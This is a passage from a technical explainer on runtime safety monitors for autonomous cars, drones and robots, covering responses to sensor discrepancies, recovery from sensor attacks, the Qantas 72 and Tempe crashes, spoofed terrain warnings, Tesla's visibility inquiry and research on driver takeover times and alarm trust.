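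The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the part of the controller that prepares the certificate has 2,162, including its software libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the safety argument for up to 100 points. In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted certificates when confetti fell in front of the lidar, but rejected them when the team made the controller filter out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches.

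The proof doesn't guarantee complete safety. A tall, thin pole can fit between the lidar points, and the monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The gaps between points also widen with distance. The model car's lidar has rows 2 degrees apart. At 56 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from motorway speed, those rows are about 2 metres apart, so most cars could fit between them. A lidar with finer resolution would narrow the gaps. Digital signatures prove that the readings came from the lidar, but they don't help if an attacker has deceived the lidar itself with laser pulses.

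Certified control is weakest at avoiding false alarms. If a bug or heavy snow prevents the controller from producing a good certificate, the monitor stops the car even when the road is clear. How often this happens depends on the controller, which nobody has verified. Certified control therefore makes it possible to prove a specific safety property with a small program, but provides no comparable guarantee against false alarms. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but acknowledge that this is harder to justify when the intervention is itself risky.

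## Choosing the automatic response

Certified control responds to any failed check by stopping the car. Other monitors can respond more mildly, which makes a false alarm less harmful. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it protects against | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the discrepancy | Losing evidence of a recurring fault | Storage and engineers' time |
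| Mark the object as doubtful | A planner that fully trusts a false object or label | Slightly more cautious driving |
| Widen the uncertainty of an object or reading | Moderate errors in position or speed | Larger gaps, less precise estimates |
| Drop or replace a sensor | A faulty or falsified sensor | Loss of a working sensor |
| Restrict speed | Dangers that the monitor cannot pin down | Delay, and an obstacle for faster traffic |
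| Switch to a fallback controller | A main controller that acts on false data | A slower or abandoned trip |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Driving on when little can be trusted | A stationary car in traffic |

How the responses rank by risk depends on the situation. Slowing down is a mild response on an empty street but a risky one in the fast lane of a motorway. Stopping isn't always safe either. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn in *SpecGuard* that a drone that lands in response to an attack may come down in a dangerous place or fall into the attacker's hands. A car must confirm that the shoulder is free before pulling over, so if the alarm concerns the camera on that side, the car may have to stop in its lane.

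Widening the uncertainty of a reading is easy in a Kalman filter. In the earlier GPS example, the gain was 0.64, so a residual of 0.9 metres moved the estimated position by 58 centimetres. Suppose the monitor responds to a series of such residuals by raising the reading's standard deviation from 0.3 to 3 metres. The gain drops to about 0.02, and the same residual moves the estimate by less than 2 centimetres. But the monitor has to keep using the old standard deviation in its own test, because with the new one the same residuals would pass.

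When uncertainty about an object is wider, the planner treats the object as taking up more space, perhaps an extra metre on each side. On a wide road the car passes at a greater distance, but on a narrow street it may be unable to pass.

### Doubting an object or deleting it

Deleting a real object from the scene can kill someone, which is far worse than the unnecessary manoeuvre that keeping a ghost can cause. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than braking unnecessarily, the car should delete an object only when the chance that it is real is below about 1 in 1,000. Alarms are rarely that reliable. In the earlier example where one track in 1,000 had a wrong label, only about one alarm in 50 was correct.

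Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard notify the planner of the anomaly instead of telling it to ignore the object, because unusual but genuine movements will cause some false alarms. Ignoring the object would also be dangerous when the alarm is correct, because PercepGuard tests whether the object's label is right, not whether the object exists. In the road tests, every false "person" was a real vehicle, and a car that ignored it would have driven into it.

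After such a notice, the planner could keep the object's measured position and speed but allow for it moving like either a person or a car. It would then follow the vehicle at a normal distance instead of braking for a pedestrian on the motorway. The car should delete an object only if it has positive evidence that the space is empty, such as lidar beams that reach the road behind the object's reported position. This evidence can mislead, because some beams also pass through a wire fence.

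### A doubtful obstacle 60 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its perception system reports a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, but the detection fails one physical check. The car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 25 metres. It can therefore drive on for 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, before it has to brake hard.

Gentle braking gives it more time. If the car slows at 2 metres per second squared, then after t seconds it has covered 20t − t² metres and needs (20 − 2t)²/16 metres for a hard stop. The last moment to start that hard stop is when

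20t − t² + (20 − 2t)²/16 = 60,

which gives t = 2.7 seconds. At ten tests per second, the monitor can run 26 more tests instead of 17.

| Response | If the obstacle is real | If it is a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Collision after 3 s at 20 m/s | No cost |
| Brake hard at once | Stops 35 m short | Stops in traffic for nothing |
| Brake gently and check | Can still stop if it brakes hard within 2.7 s | Loses at most 5.4 m/s |

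Hard braking also endangers whoever is behind. If another car is 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, it will hit the first car at a relative speed of 12 metres per second. With gentle braking, the gap shrinks by only about 2 metres during the reaction time, and the brake lights warn the driver that more braking may follow. If five more tests show that the obstacle is a ghost, the car has slowed by only 1 metre per second.

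These figures leave no safety margin. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car should stop checking somewhat earlier. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it has half a second to check if it holds its speed and 1.1 seconds if it brakes gently while checking. If it is still unsure whether the obstacle is real when that time runs out, it has to choose between the two risks, and in most cases it should brake.

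Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) also prefer small corrections, and criticise earlier systems for blunt responses such as emergency braking. Their program, *REDriver*, calculates how close the planned trajectory comes to breaking a rule, such as a traffic law, and looks for the change that gives the greatest improvement for the smallest alteration. It assumes that the sensor data are accurate, so to use it with a physical consistency monitor, engineers would have to represent doubt about the data explicitly, for example as a larger obstacle.

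### Growing an estimate from the last consistent state

When two sensors disagree about where a person is, the system can stop using both and work out where the person could have gone. If the person was last reliably located t seconds ago, with an error of at most r₀, and can move no faster than v_max, the person must now be within a distance of

r = r₀ + v_max t

of that position. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, use this idea to protect workers from factory robots. A camera system and a radio tag both locate each worker, and the monitor considers them consistent if they have agreed to within 5 centimetres for the last half second. Otherwise it assumes that the worker has been moving at top speed since the last consistent position. The robot stops if the worker could have crossed the virtual fence around it.

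For example, suppose a worker was 5 metres from the fence, r₀ is 0.8 metres and the top speed is 2 metres per second. If the disagreement lasts 2.1 seconds, the robot has to stop. A disagreement of half a second would have no effect, so brief false alarms don't stop the robot unless someone is already close to the fence.

The starting position has to be right. In 1,000 simulated one-minute runs, Balakrishnan and colleagues checked how far the sensor readings could be from the truth while still agreeing with each other. They calculated that the error would stay within 0.8 metres in at least 95 percent of runs. That figure covers only the errors in their simulator, and a common cause could still mislead both systems. They did not measure how often robots would stop unnecessarily.

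On a road, the estimate grows too quickly to be useful for long. A pedestrian 4 metres from the lane who could run at 12 metres per second might reach it in a third of a second, so a car that applied this limit would have to stop for almost every disagreement about someone on the pavement. If the car assumed a maximum of 2 metres per second, it would have two seconds, but the estimate would no longer be a guarantee. The method is more practical for objects that vanish from detection. In the Apollo experiment, it would have kept the deer in the scene after the camera and lidar both missed it.

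### Replacing a sensor's readings

Once the monitor has identified the faulty sensor, the vehicle may be able to operate without it. *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues) describes a system in which each physical sensor has a software backup, a state-space model that predicts what the sensor should report. During an attack, the prediction replaces the compromised sensor's reading while the other sensors continue to work normally.

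Predictions become less accurate the longer they run without correction. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, a position calculated from it will be wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. A software backup can therefore cover a short attack or help a drone land, but it can't replace GPS for the rest of a flight.

The vehicle also needs a reliable estimate of its state from which to start recovering. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes DeLorean, which stores recent states and uses them to rebuild only the quantities that the compromised sensor supplied. If someone falsifies the GPS signal, the vehicle rebuilds its position but keeps its measured tilt. The stored states are trustworthy only if the attack was detected in time. If the detector took half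 a second to raise the alarm, the last half second of data is false, and a slow attack could corrupt all the stored states before it was detected.

*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the controller's commands. An ordinary feedback controller continually corrects the difference between the target and the measured state, so a false measurement leads directly to a false correction. Dash, Li and colleagues trained a second, feed-forward controller designed to withstand such attacks. It monitors the main controller and takes over during an attack so that the vehicle can complete its mission. They report that 83 percent of missions under attack succeeded in their tests, compared with 13 percent for software sensors.

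SpecGuard, a later paper that shares two authors with PID-Piper, found a much smaller difference. Under attacks designed to escape detection, PID-Piper completed 40 percent of missions, software sensors 35 percent and DeLorean 43 percent. The missions were simulated in varied environments, including dense cities and bad weather. A method that only keeps the vehicle in the air or near its path can still steer it into a building, and most failed recoveries ended in a collision.

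SpecGuard is designed to respect such limits during recovery. It rebuilds the state with DeLorean's method and then uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good actions. The reward depends on how well the vehicle keeps to 12 rules, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles and inside a permitted area, and it falls gradually as the vehicle approaches a limit. When Dash and colleagues instead based the reward only on whether the vehicle had kept each rule, the controller broke rules in about 25 percent of cases even without an attack.

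SpecGuard completed 92 percent of simulated missions under obvious attacks and 90 percent under stealthy ones. Its failed missions under obvious attacks caused no collisions. It completed 90 percent of missions on a real drone and 100 percent on a real rover, but these percentages may cover either all 20 missions on each vehicle or only ten. The attacks changed the sensor data in software and affected only one type of sensor at a time. The team used existing detection and diagnosis methods without measuring those methods' errors again, so an incorrect diagnosis could make the results worse.

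### Switching to a fallback controller

A fallback controller should be simpler than the one it replaces. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller does the normal driving, and a simple one that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions can take over. The proof is useful only if the switch happens while the simple controller can still prevent harm.

For example, suppose the simple controller stays in lane and brakes at b metres per second squared. If switching takes τ seconds, the system must switch before the distance to the obstacle falls below

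d = vτ + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second, with b = 8 and τ = 0.2 seconds, this distance is 29 metres. A system that switched at 25 metres would be too late, even if the simple controller worked as its proof required.

The proof also assumes that the simple controller receives correct inputs. If a false speed reading causes the alarm, both controllers may calculate the wrong stopping distance. The simple controller needs sensors that the fault does not affect, or an assumption cautious enough to cover the error. Switching controllers is therefore a better remedy for faulty planning software than for false sensor data.

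SpecGuard uses the same arrangement, but its fallback is a neural network that nobody has proved safe. Dash and colleagues compared this version with one in which the network flew the vehicle all the time. The fallback version learned four times faster, because it only had to handle attacks, and brought the vehicle back to a safe state three times faster.

They also tested the effect of false alarms by deliberately activating the fallback in 500 simulated missions without an attack. It broke none of the 12 rules. This result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent of missions, and a fallback on a busy road could face situations that the simulator did not include.

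The system also needs a rule for returning to the main controller. SpecGuard does this once the detector reports that the attack has ended. An attacker who knows this could repeatedly pause until the switch and then resume, making the vehicle alternate between the two controllers. Requiring several seconds of clean data before each return would prevent rapid switching, and staying in the fallback after repeated alarms would end the alternation altogether. Both measures would also keep the vehicle in the fallback longer after false alarms.

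### Warnings graded by how soon harm could follow

An alarm's urgency depends on how much damage could happen before the next check, as well as on how likely the fault is. In the earlier GPS example, an attacker could shift the estimated position by about 3.2 metres every second without an alarm. Such an attack could push a drone into a building 100 metres away in about half a minute, or into one 10 metres away in about three seconds. At 100 metres, the monitor could record more data and check further, but at 10 metres the drone should slow down or move away from the building even though its readings look normal.

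*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for industrial plants. In its example, an attacker slowly falsifies the level reading of a chemical reactor, which overflows 34 hours later without setting off the chi-squared test's alarm. The paper's system calculates whether an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold could push the plant into an unsafe state, and how close that state is. Measuring how close the reported level is to the limit would not help, because the report is false.

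Azzam and colleagues compare a warning from this system to a failed login attempt, which is suspicious but does not prove that an attack is happening. They propose a low threshold for warnings that could start more intensive data collection, since evidence stored in the control devices might not survive an accident. Operators could respond to more critical warnings by taking safety measures. A plant that normally runs close to its limits would probably produce many warnings, so the low threshold should trigger only minor responses.

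*Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to unauthorised drones near no-fly zones. The monitor receives frequent readings that an attacker might falsify and less frequent readings from a protected sensor. It considers every error in the vulnerable reading that is physically possible and consistent with the prediction, then uses the one that gives the highest probability that the drone is in or near the zone. It does this whether or not the chi-squared test has raised an alarm.

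The calculation depends on a limit to how far the attacker can shift the reading, so a reading far from the zone can lower the estimated risk. If the shift were unlimited, any reading could hide any error, and the highest probability would be the same whatever the vulnerable sensor reported. The monitor then grades its warnings by how the risk develops over time, treating a persistent or recurring risk differently from a single brief peak.

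### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a filter on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, failed to block repeated brief errors. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down in response. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling.

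The aircraft had three units that each measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing can stall, and the computers can lower the nose to prevent it. The computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If the first or second value differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds.

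This worked well for a single error. But on flight 72, one unit produced a series of false values, or spikes, and marked them as valid. It probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. When two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the second could get past the filter as the holding period for the first ended. The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had the information they needed to identify the faulty one.

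The filter had treated each spike as a separate event. Airbus changed this with new software (ATSB, 2011). The software no longer holds a stored value for 1.2 seconds, and it adds more checks that the three values agree. It also monitors each value for inconsistency and oscillation over time. If it finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Until the new software was ready, Airbus told crews to switch off a faulty unit themselves.

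A false alarm does more harm when the rejection is permanent, because the aircraft loses a working source of data for hours. It also leaves only two units, too few to identify a later fault by comparison. That is acceptable on an aircraft with three units and a low rate of false alarms. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had affected an aircraft's path. Permanent rejection would not work in a car whose camera monitor raises several false alarms a day, because each one would switch off the camera for the rest of the trip.

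### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did in that time.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
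| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. Each time the class changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the woman as a new object. It also assumed that unknown objects were stationary. As a result, it never predicted that she would cross the road, even though her successive positions led steadily across it. In Gilpin's simulation the changing labels came from the vision system, but in the NTSB's record most of them came from the lidar.

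The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very rapid increase in braking. The software then suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard again. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit the woman at 17 metres per second (39 miles per hour).

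Besides the delay, Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase was a problem. The speeds in the NTSB's table put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. The software could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. By a rough calculation, even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit her at 14 or 15 metres per second. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 10.

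Earlier, milder braking would have been as effective. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 metres per second. If it had treated the object as doubtful and slowed at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached that point a second later, at about 10 metres per second. In that second, the woman could have walked more than a metre further, and the software would have had more time to recognise the danger.

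The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, since developers expect false alarms in an experimental system. It criticised combining the delay with the decision not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. An independent research centre later tested a standard car of the same model in similar conditions, and it either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

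After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when the object's class changed. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, which leaves more time for checks than the 45 miles per hour it had allowed before.

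Uber relied on the human operator to brake during the one-second delay, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been watching a programme on a phone. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to respond.

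## Warning the driver or operator

A warning helps only if it leaves a person time to look up, understand the scene and act. The alert in Tempe came too late for that, and many perception discrepancies also leave too little time.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people resuming control from an automated car. Takeover time is usually measured from the takeover request to the driver's first braking or steering. The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent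 effect.

An average of study means hides the drivers who are slow to respond, and they matter most. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two members of the team, notes that individual times could be much longer than the study means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The mean and standard deviation also rose together, so conditions that slow the average driver tend to spread the times out as well. The pooled figures measure when drivers acted, not whether they did the right thing.

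*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when asked to at motorway speed, with no emergency. The median was 4.6 seconds, but the slowest response took 25.7 seconds. When the drivers had been reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds.

Part of that difference from the 2.7-second average comes from motivation. Drivers take longer to respond when the first alert gives them more time, presumably because they use the time to put down what they are holding and look around. A slow response to an early warning is therefore not a reason to warn later. But the 2.7-second average is too optimistic to design for, because it comes largely from urgent tests in which participants expected something to happen.

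A more recent review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, estimates that takeover alerts shorten takeover times by 64.7 percent and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, shorten them by 14.8 percent. Comparisons across studies also reflect differences in roads, tasks and participants, so neither percentage predicts the effect in a particular car.

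### What a driver can learn in time to help

After a warning, a car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver responds plus its braking distance. The totals below assume braking at 8 metres per second squared.

| Driver's response time | At 10 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average of study means) | 33 m | 137 m |
| 6.1 s (median after reading) | 67 m | 239 m |
| 10 s | 106 m | 356 m |
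| 25.7 s (slowest, no emergency) | 263 m | 827 m |

The monitor's own detection delay comes on top. At motorway speed, every second it spends confirming a discrepancy adds 30 metres.

In the earlier example of a doubtful obstacle 60 metres ahead, the car had 1.75 seconds before it had to brake hard, or 2.7 seconds if it slowed gently in the meantime. Even the average driver would respond too late or only just in time. The car therefore has to handle ghost obstacles in its path, labels that suddenly change, and objects that vanish a short distance ahead without the driver's help. It can tell the driver afterwards what happened.

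A warning is appropriate when a discrepancy persists but the car can still drive safely for some time. For example, the GPS position may drift from the wheel-speed estimate on a car that can hold its lane by camera, or a dirty lens may make one camera disagree with the others. Fog visible from far away may also leave enough time for a warning.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for digital technology companies, proposed a similar division in comments on rules for automated driving. If lane markings briefly disappeared, the system could wait to see whether they returned before requesting a takeover. If a sensor failed, the system would request a takeover immediately and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver did not respond. After a severe failure, the car could start the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

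These times apply to Level 3 automation, which allows drivers to look away until the car alerts them. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. An attentive Level 2 driver may need only a second or so to brake, so a warning about an object close ahead can still help. However, the operator in Tempe was also supposed to be watching the road, and a designer who assumes such a quick response is relying on the driver to be attentive when the warning is most needed.

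### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on without checking when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and missed events to weaken reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Students kept a cursor on a moving target while watching for system failures, either without an automatic aid or with one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. As expected, the aid that missed failures affected only reliance. The aid that gave false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more. Apparently, people who have learned that an alarm is often wrong also stop trusting its silence.

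This is an argument against setting a very low threshold for warnings to a car's driver, even though a single miss is more dangerous than a single false alarm. It does not show where the threshold should be, because people in a laboratory only lose points for a miss. They also get much more practice in an experiment where failures come every few minutes than they would in years of driving.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, set the share of true alarms at 25, 50 or 75 percent. About nine in ten participants responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. The rest mostly responded to all or none. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when missing a danger is much worse than making an unnecessary check, because someone who responds to a random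 quarter of the alarms will ignore three quarters of the true ones.

Real danger is rare on the road, so the share of true alarms would be far below 25 percent, as Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued for collision warnings in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems*. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that detects 99.9 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in about 6 percent of harmless situations is right in only about one alarm in 60. They concluded that designers should consider the share of true alarms when setting the threshold, since that is what the driver experiences.

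### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid with a reliability below about 70 percent was worse than no aid. This threshold is a poor guide for warnings about rare events, because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct. The collision warning in the last example is correct in about 94 percent of situations, even though 59 of its 60 alarms are false. A program that never raised an alarm would be correct in 99.9 percent of those situations.

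A later field study also found no sign of a cut-off based on the share of false alarms. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined alerts about aircraft on converging paths at five American control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond to them later. They could see both aircraft on the radar display and had often acted before the alert came.

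A driver who is looking at a phone has no such display, but drivers still seem to judge a false alarm partly by whether they can see what caused it. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) distinguished alarms with no visible cause from unnecessary alarms, where the car ahead braked but the driver did not need to act. Alarms with no visible cause reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary ones increased them.

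That result is a problem for a physical consistency monitor. When a lidar ghost triggers an alarm, the driver looks up and sees an empty road, just as they would after a random false alarm. The alarm was correct, since the input was false, but the driver learns to distrust it. This is another reason not to alert the driver to such discrepancies unless there is something for the driver to do.

The available evidence doesn't support any universal minimum for how often alarms must be right. How many false alarms people tolerate depends on how easily they can check an alarm and how much effort responding takes. A request to look at the road can be wrong more often than a request to take the wheel, because responding takes only a glance.

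### What to put in the warning

A driver needs to know how urgent the situation is, where to look and what to do. Sound or vibration should convey the urgency, because a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a light on the dashboard.

A warning can convey a location or an action very briefly, for example with a tone from the left or the words "Brake now". The evidence for that location or action must be fairly strong, because directing a driver to look left when the danger is on the right may be worse than a plain tone. If the monitor has detected only that the camera and radar disagree, it can signal the driver to take over but should not name an obstacle.

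It is less clear whether to add a reason. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested this with 64 people in a simulated car that braked automatically. Each driver heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the messages most. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the car.

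The helpful reason in that experiment was two words about the road, whereas a monitor's diagnosis would be something like "Lidar and camera disagree about an object ahead". That reason is correct but gives the driver nothing to look for. It also takes over three seconds to say at an ordinary rate of two and a half words per second, and in that time a car at motorway speed travels nearly 100 metres. Reasons like those Gilpin's system generates are better suited to an engineer reading a log.

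A system can explain a takeover request after the driver has taken over, so that the explanation takes no time from the takeover, though the benefit is modest. In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) gave drivers such explanations, which improved their sense of understanding the system but did not measurably increase their trust in it.

Staged warnings start mildly and become more insistent as the danger grows. *Collision warning design to mitigate driver distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) compared them with single warnings in a simulator, where drivers used an email system while the car ahead sometimes braked. With staged warnings, drivers kept a greater safety margin, responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance warnings, and trusted the system more.

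Staging fits the threshold analysis well because a mild warning does little harm when it is wrong, so it can come early. But drivers receive more warnings in total, most of which lead to nothing. If the early stage is a yellow symbol that appears on every sunny evening, they will probably stop noticing it. Staging also needs time, so it works for approaching fog but not for a ghost 60 metres ahead.

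### False terrain warnings in airliners

Airline pilots have had false alarms from terrain warning systems that were working correctly on false position data. These systems compare the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and call "pull up" if a collision seems close. In many aircraft, the position comes from satellite navigation. Spoofers broadcast false navigation signals, usually to mislead drones or missiles, and an airliner that receives them may calculate the wrong position. The system can then warn of a mountain while the aircraft is cruising several kilometres above any terrain.

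Interference with satellite navigation can cause false terrain warnings, some with a command to pull up, according to Safety Information Bulletin 2022-02, which the European aviation regulator, EASA, revised in July 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, reported in September 2024 that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 at the start of that year. In a joint plan published in June 2025, EASA and the airline association IATA treat interference as a continuing problem and call for better reporting, backup navigation and coordination with the military.

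Under the normal procedure, a crew that gets a pull-up warning at night or in cloud must climb at once, without stopping to diagnose the cause. In daylight, with the terrain clearly in sight, they may treat the warning as a caution. This procedure makes sense when false warnings are rare, because an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with hitting a mountain. Repeated false warnings on the same route make the procedure harder to follow, since crews begin to expect them.

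Crews who know that their position is false and that they are well above all terrain can switch off the part of the system that uses the map. Other warnings still work because they rely on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. But the false position may persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area. The crew could then descend towards an airport with the map-based warnings switched off, or have them on but be reluctant to believe them.

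A physical consistency check could prevent some of these warnings. An airliner's inertial navigation drifts by only a few kilometres an hour, so a satellite position that jumps 100 kilometres in a second must be wrong, and the terrain system should stop using it. A spoofer who shifts the position slowly would be harder to catch, like any adaptive attacker. The crew would still need to know that the map-based protection was no longer available, through a message such as "Terrain warnings unavailable, position unreliable". Unlike a false command to climb, this message would leave a crew at cruising height plenty of time to act.

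### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's driver assistance system raises the opposite concern, that warnings come too late or not at all. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene. FSD relies on cameras alone to perceive its surroundings. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when conditions reduce the cameras' visibility.

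The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency believes there may have been more crashes, because Tesla's crash labelling had gaps.

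The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall and covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

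Tesla's software tests whether the cameras can see, but a monitor that tests whether what they report is physically possible might have caught something that the visibility check missed. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A vehicle that vanishes from the middle of the lane breaks the rule that solid objects persist, even if the image passes the visibility check. That rule would not help with a vehicle that the cameras never detected, but a radar might have helped.

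In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. An engineer could divide the delay for any warning in the same way.

Each part uses up time that the driver needs. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second approaches a bank of dust 200 metres ahead, with a stopped lorry just inside it. If the software needs three seconds to recognise the dust and one more to issue the alert, the car will have travelled 120 metres. Braking takes 56 of the remaining 80 metres, which leaves the driver 0.8 seconds to respond. Cutting the recognition time to one second would give the driver 2.8 seconds, about the average takeover time in the pooled studies.

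In its letter, the agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Based on the evidence about takeover requests, drivers are likely to respond more slowly to a silent alert. The change could be defensible if the old alert often sounded unnecessarily, because drivers may have learned to ignore it. Judging that would require the numbers of correct and false detections before and after the change. The agency has requested these numbers, along with the trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking.

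Drivers' expectations also affect how they respond to a warning. NHTSA asks whether several public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, overstate what FSD can do, including one that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over when a yellow message about poor visibility appears.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the design of driver alerts and on efforts to reduce false alarms. The inquiry appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

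### What UN rules require

UN vehicle regulations set different requirements for cars that a driver supervises and cars that drive themselves. They apply in countries that have adopted them, including Japan and most of Europe but not the United States.

The relevant regulation for supervised systems such as FSD is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in force since 22 September 2024. It leaves the driver responsible for the car and identifies overreliance as a risk. It requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give increasingly insistent warnings if not. The first amendments, included in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), took effect on 26 September 2025.

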